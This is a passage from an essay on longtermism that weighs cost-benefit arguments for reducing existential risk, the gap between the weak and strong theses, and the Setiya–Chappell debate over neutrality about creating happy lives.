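The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction, which they defend mainly by calling it a low bar. If the measures cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points, they fail the test on the cautious figures. The case for the pandemic measures is more secure because it can rest on how often pandemics like COVID-19 have happened. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

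The study shows that governments underspend by their own standards, but it does not show that a donor should choose these measures over malaria nets. If the measures prevent 5 million deaths in expectation for $400 billion, each life costs $80,000, or 20 times the $4,000 in the worked example. Lifland had made this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. A donor who can help anyone should look for the best opportunity anywhere, so the US government's willingness to pay for American lives is not the right threshold.

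In Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermism's remaining role is to win support for what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

They also say that longtermists should commit to not pressing governments for more than cost-benefit analysis and the public's willingness to pay justify, even in private and even after governments have funded everything that passes that test. One reason they give is that people may fear longtermists would go too far if they had power. This is a better answer to the suspicion of bait and switch than anything MacAskill offered, because the public would know where longtermists will stop. The commitment applies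 only to politics, so private donors could still give as they like.

### How far the standard argument reaches

Accepting the usual argument for strong longtermism may commit someone to little in practice. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism. On the minimal view, it is extremely important for the far future that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers direct significantly more resources to reducing risks from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. On the expansive view, there are many very different ways to improve the far future, its interests should decide nearly every choice anyone makes, and this would remain true even if the world spent more than half its income on improving the far future.

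Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal view. It uses a few examples of risks and kinds of decision, and it considers the value of the next dollar, which could fall quickly as spending grows. The argument is compatible with spending less than 2 percent of world output and with ignoring the far future when choosing breakfast. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad also argues that the thesis may hold for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

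They illustrate how much the ideal budget depends on the value of that next dollar. Suppose the world spends 0.001 percent of its output on reducing existential risk, and that each doubling of this spending does as much good as the last, as with ordinary consumption. If an extra dollar spent on risk now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the ideal budget is about 0.25 percent of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is about 71 percent.

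In the first case a strong longtermist wants 250 times as much spending as now, and someone with the weak thesis could support most of the increase. This is good evidence for MacAskill's claim that the two views recommend the same things at current levels of spending. In the second case their recommendations would differ long before the world reached 71 percent. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others that it is 10,000 or more, so longtermists disagree about how far the modest thesis supports their priorities.

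### If the advice is so easy to justify

The better this reply works, the more it invites Reich and Manuali's complaint that the modest thesis is trivial.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made a friendly version of this objection in a 2022 blog post, *Against Longtermism*. He accepted much of the practical advice in Ord's *The Precipice* and agreed that people take existential risks too lightly. He objected only to justifying caution by what might happen a million years from now. He thought humanity might well face a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century, which would leave it almost no chance of lasting a million years. He also doubted that anyone knows what would help over such a period. A nuclear war that nearly destroyed civilisation might delay more dangerous technologies and teach the survivors caution, so it could be the best thing for the very long run. But we do know that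 such a war would be terrible for us, our children and our grandchildren, and he considered that reason enough to avoid it.

Chappell replied the next day in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022). He said that harm to the next few generations would not be reason enough to avoid a nuclear war if the war really were the only way to save humanity, though he did not find that scenario remotely credible. In his view, longtermism makes a practical difference by raising the stakes, because avoiding nuclear war matters much more once you count everyone who might live later. He thought it also makes research into how to influence the far future very valuable.

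Schwitzgebel had also argued that you can reasonably care more about your children than about your distant descendants. Chappell asked him to imagine that everyone alive could burn all the fossil fuels and enjoy two centuries of luxury, leaving all later people with difficult lives on a damaged planet. Schwitzgebel agreed that this would clearly be wrong, but said it showed only that you can discount the future too steeply.

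In the comments, Chappell argued that increasing humanity's wealth and knowledge is good for the long run by default. Schwitzgebel answered that technological growth has probably made the 21st century more dangerous than the 17th. Chappell granted that particular technologies bring new risks but denied that this leaves us clueless about everything else. Schwitzgebel has since developed his doubts in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, where he gives no weight to effects a billion years away but welcomes longtermists' practical suggestions for the next several hundred years.

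Chappell rebuts the claim that longtermism adds nothing, since a reason can matter even when other reasons support the same action. But making an outcome more important changes what people do only when something else competes for the money or effort. Schwitzgebel, for example, would want to avoid a nuclear war whether or not he accepted longtermism.

The other answer to the charge of triviality, which Chappell gives for beneficentrism, is that people can neglect a truism. Almost nobody thinks preventing the next pandemic is a bad idea. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that the $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention in President Biden's Build Back Better bill disappeared when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act, not long after COVID-19 killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. They attribute this to a collective action problem. A safer world is in nearly everyone's interest, but each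 person who works for one bears much of the burden and gets very little of the benefit. People who care about future generations have an extra motive to do the work.

This seems right to me, and it is a good reason to repeat the advice. It gives less support to longtermism as a philosophical thesis, because people here are mostly neglecting their own safety.

### Where longtermists still need the strong thesis

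Very small probabilities are the clearest case. In his post, Schwitzgebel imagined a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^18 future lives. This is worth a billion lives in expectation, and he suggested that a longtermist should be willing to spend at least a trillion dollars on it. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same chance is worth eight lives, or $32,000 at the price in the worked example. Giving the far future equal weight raises this to $64,000. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar distinction in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He is convinced that extinction-level risks deserve attention, mostly because he thinks they are very large and very neglected. He is less sure that people should work on them if the risks were very small.

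Justifying large sacrifices also requires the strong thesis. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it regarded the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from everyone else, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund this. They think voters would reject such a policy, and that it would reduce existential risk only a little more than a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which would already fund the best measures. If they are right, longtermists lose little by giving up the strong thesis in politics.

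Longtermists who defend only the modest thesis lose more when they have to rank the far future above global poverty. Masrani quotes a calculation from Greaves and MacAskill's draft in which $10,000 spent on preventing a repressive world government does as much good as saving 100 lives, while the same sum spent on malaria nets saves about three. The calculation assumes a quadrillion future lives, and nearly all of the benefit goes to them. Without those lives, AI safety might still rank above global poverty if Lifland's $375 figure is roughly right, but slower projects, such as improving institutions or values over centuries, almost certainly would not.

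Writers were still using both kinds of justification in 2025 and 2026. Shulman and Thornley updated their case based on present people's interests, and in March 2025 Forum users linked to Alexander's post in discussions of 80,000 Hours' decision to focus more on advanced AI. Floris (2026) argues from rights that protecting distant future people should be a key moral priority even if they are not our moral equals. Bentham's Bulldog defended the strong thesis in the same year. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets could use Bentham's Bulldog's argument to rank them, but would get from Floris only the advice that both the future and the present matter.

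## Setiya and Chappell on whether the modest thesis is itself contested

A request can be small and still depend on a claim that many people reject. Suppose someone asks you for five dollars to have a priest pray for the dead. If you think prayers do nothing for the dead, you have no reason to give the money. Weak longtermism might have the same problem. Longtermists who ask for only a modest share of the world's attention still have to explain why a long future would be good, and part of their answer is that it would contain a great many happy people who would otherwise never exist.

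Setiya objects to that part because people can want whoever is alive in 2200 to have a decent planet without wanting there to be more of them. MacAskill's simple premises therefore support a big civilisation only if creating a happy life makes the world better. MacAskill knows this, and writes in the book that population ethics is crucial for longtermism because "it greatly affects how we should evaluate ...". Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes the line and finds the dependence odd, since someone can want civilisation to survive without any theory of how many people there should be.

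### The case for neutrality

Setiya prefers the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. He compares three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the second outcome kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills only 80 million more. Many people would therefore see a bigger gap between the first two outcomes than between the last two. A longtermist sees the reverse, because survivors could repopulate the planet, while extinction also prevents trillions of births. Setiya says that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". Steele (2022) sets out to answer this passage in *Neutrality about creating good lives*.

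The total view, on which more well-being is always better, does count the missing births as a loss. But it leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose world A has 10 people with wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, and world Z has 2,000 people with lives barely worth living, each worth 1 unit. A contains 1,000 units and Z contains 2,000, so on the total view Z is better. The same is true however good the lives in A are, as long as Z has enough people.

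You can reach the same conclusion by steps that each look harmless. If you add 10 people at 10 units each to A, nobody is worse off and the total rises to 1,100. Giving all 20 people 60 units each then raises the total to 1,200 and removes the inequality. If you repeat these steps often enough, you arrive at an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Neutrality lets you reject the first step, because adding the 10 people was no improvement.

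MacAskill offers five arguments against neutrality in the book. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe to the Future* describes the one from the philosopher John Broome as the most sophisticated. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or a child with an even better life. If having no child is exactly as good as having either child, then the two lives must be equally good, which they are not.

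Setiya replies that having the child and staying childless are "on a par", which is different from being equally good. He says a better-paid job as a philosopher is better than a worse-paid one, yet both can be on a par with being a poet. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this violates transitivity (if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z), Chappell took Setiya's side. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who developed the idea of parity, never meant it to be transitive. So Broome's argument defeats only a crude version of neutrality.

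### Chappell's answer

Chappell replied to Setiya in a 2022 post on the Forum. He complains that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality, dismisses the total view because of the repugnant conclusion, and never mentions the drawbacks of neutrality. He adds in parentheses that MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism.

The parenthesis is correct, and critics still overlook it. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) says longtermism implies that "our primary goal should be to produce as many descendants as possible", but MacAskill's definition doesn't commit anyone to that. Setiya had some excuse, though, since Plant also read the book as arguing for the total view. And a thesis much weaker than total utilitarianism can still depend on the claim that happy lives are worth creating.

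Most of Chappell's post is about the troubling implications of neutrality. If happy lives add no value, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. A good enough party for everyone alive today would then more than make up for letting humanity die out. Readers who find that acceptable can imagine Cleopatra making the same choice two thousand years ago.

He also argues that neutrality does not give Setiya what he wants from it. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion repugnant presumably thinks A is better than Z, but on neutrality the two are only on a par. Steele's handout helps show why. If neutrality is true, adding 1,990 people to A whose lives are worth exactly zero makes A no worse. Z has the same number of people as this enlarged A, with twice the total well-being and perfect equality, so Z is better than the enlarged A. If Z were worse than the original A, the enlarged A would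 also be worse than the original, which contradicts neutrality. The argument assumes that for populations of equal size, more well-being equally shared is better, which few people would want to deny.

Chappell asks for a view on which utopia is better than both Z and the barren rock. The table gives his assessment of the options. On a critical-range view, only lives above some level of quality improve the world, and lives in a range below it are neutral. On a variable-value view, each extra life adds less value as the population grows.

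| View | Utopia better than Z? | Utopia better than a barren rock? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | No | Yes |
| Neutrality | No, on a par | No, on a par |
| Critical range | No, on a par | Yes |
| Variable value | Possibly | Yes |

Chappell's last argument is that the same puzzle comes up within one life. Enough drab moments, each barely worth having, could add up to more well-being than a century in utopia, yet most people would choose the century. Being neutral about extra moments can't solve this, because then an early death would do no harm. He says that whatever solves the puzzle for one life might as well solve it for populations.

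This removes a reason for adopting neutrality but does not refute neutrality itself. Its defenders think it matters that someone who dies young loses the years they would have had, whereas a couple's decision not to have a child deprives no one of such years. Chappell admitted in the comments that he could not argue a committed opponent out of indifference to future happy people. He wanted to show readers with ordinary views that neutrality has drawbacks.

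### What the commenters said

One commenter answered that people have other reasons to be neutral about creating happy lives. If new happy lives can outweigh anything, they can outweigh the freedom, life goals and even the lives of people who already exist. Enough new happy lives can also outweigh horrific suffering, which philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion. The commenter preferred a theory on which a new child's happiness could never make up for a parent's overall loss.

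Chappell thinks people can refuse extreme sacrifices without denying that new lives have value. You may keep both your kidneys even though the lives of dialysis patients have value, and he says the same about pregnancy. The analogy is a good reply to the fear that longtermists would oblige people to have children. A critic in the comments on *The No Duty No Good Fallacy* had a different worry, that longtermists will want everyone to think and act as if having children were morally good. The analogy is a weaker reply to this, because most of us admire people who donate a kidney.

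Another commenter pointed out that Chappell's reply does not help if the people who suffer also live in the future. A present person can claim a right to put themselves first, but that has no bearing on whether blissful lives in the year 5000 outweigh miserable ones then. This is a good objection, though it supports giving extra weight to suffering more than it supports neutrality.

The Cleopatra example drew the sharpest exchange. A commenter said it begs the question, because we imagine Cleopatra taking away the lives we have, when people who never existed would not have lost anything. On this view, you can be glad to be alive and still not mind the thought that an earlier generation might have chosen to be the last. The commenter added that many people now alive want humanity to continue, and that their art, science and institutions would lose much of their point if it didn't, so neutrality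 recommends an empty planet only if nobody cares about any of this. Chappell answered that he was appealing to people's gladness at having come into existence, not their wish to avoid death. That does not quite meet the objection, because the dispute is over whether such gladness gives anyone a reason to create people.

### A view in between

Chappell does not hold the total view either. In a later book with three other philosophers, he says that having an extra child yourself is no substitute for rescuing a child who is drowning. He distinguishes our strong reasons to care about particular people for their own sake from our weaker, impersonal reasons to want the world to contain more good lives. One reader reported the opposite intuition, that creating a happy person could be better than doubling the happiness of someone already happy.

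Chappell thinks the weaker reasons can add up, so that preventing extinction should be a very high priority on many views besides total utilitarianism. He does not say how much weaker they are. Suppose, for illustration, that a future life counts for one hundredth of a present one. On Setiya's figure of 8 trillion people still to come, the future then counts for as much as 80 billion present people, or 10 times everyone alive. That weight is large but not overwhelming, and the conservative pandemic estimate in the worked example would still fail. With 10^24 future lives, however, the future would count for over a trillion times as much as everyone alive.

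So the view in between is moderate about value but does not guarantee moderate conclusions about what to do. Chappell seems comfortable with this. When two of his co-authors asked whether a tiny chance of averting extinction could be worth more than saving many lives for certain, he argued that this is basically undeniable, given the right kind of probabilities.

### What is left if neutrality is true

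MacAskill says in the book that someone who accepts neutrality might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. They would not regard the absence of future generations as a moral loss in itself, but they could still try to limit climate change or prevent a centuries-long dictatorship. The bibliography site PhilPapers likewise states that longtermism can be true even if preventing extinction is not especially valuable. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, disputes the idea that longtermism clearly fails once you deny the total view or a similar premise. He attributes this idea to Setiya, among others.

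Plant nevertheless calls neutrality a "severe challenge", and explained in reply to a critic that longtermists in practice mostly want to prevent extinction so that many happy generations can exist. Both sides are right, because the weak thesis survives neutrality but the priorities change. The critic conceded that longtermists who accepted neutrality should move some resources away from risks that threaten only extinction, perhaps including pandemics, and towards ones that could make the future miserable. Most defenders of neutrality also agree that creating a miserable life is bad. If miserable lives count against the future and happy ones count for nothing, extinction could even be an improvement, as Greaves and MacAskill noted.

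Hardly anyone in the far future will exist regardless of what we do now, which complicates what sounds like the safest part of longtermism, improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. Policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations they produce entirely different people. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries landmines that will explode in 200 years. The victims would never have been born without the policy, and if their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Yet nearly everyone thinks burying the mines is wrong, which suggests that future well-being matters whoever has it. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that the problem still leaves room to deny that we ought to improve the far future merely because doing so would be best.

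Preventing the deaths of people now alive remains a reason to reduce extinction risk, but even this depends on how someone works out neutrality. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because adding neutral lives can stop gains to other people from making an outcome better, or losses from making it worse. In Steele's example, two people have well-being of 3 each. One of them rises to 4, and a third person is born at 1. This seems to be an improvement, since one person gained and the birth was neutral. But suppose the first two had stayed at 3 and the third person had also been born at 3. That outcome is on a par with the starting point and better than the outcome with 4, 3 and 1, so the outcome with 4, 3 and 1 cannot be better than the starting point. Steele thinks this could make even world peace no better than extinction, despite the enormous benefit to the living.

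A defender of neutrality can avoid this problem by counting only people who will exist whatever we do. Peace is then clearly better, but the calculation leaves out almost everyone in the far future. Johann Frick has tried to avoid this choice by treating our reasons to make people happy as conditional, a little like our reasons to keep promises. You have no duty to make a promise, but if you make one, you should keep it. On this view, we need not create future people, but if they will exist, we should want their lives to go well.

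Extinction could also be bad for reasons that do not depend on the number of births. On a page recommending Setiya's essay, Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, says people should care about "the continuation of the human story", with its unfinished work against injustice and ignorance. This gives someone who accepts neutrality a reason to protect humanity, but they cannot multiply it by trillions of future lives.

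### Does this answer the charge of retreat?

Chappell's argument answers only part of the charge. He defends a claim about value, and you could accept his whole argument while still thinking that MacAskill's short summary misled people. Torres's complaint about the shift from helping future people to creating them would also stand, because a writer who wins agreement to the first and then relies on the second has made the mistake Shackel described, whether or not both are good.

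MacAskill tells readers what follows if they accept neutrality. But he should not have called the premises uncontroversial if he meant them to support the case for a bigger civilisation. A reader who accepts neutrality can still agree that the long-term future is a key moral priority, but would have much less reason to pay for the refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss, because nearly all the people who would benefit from them would otherwise never exist.
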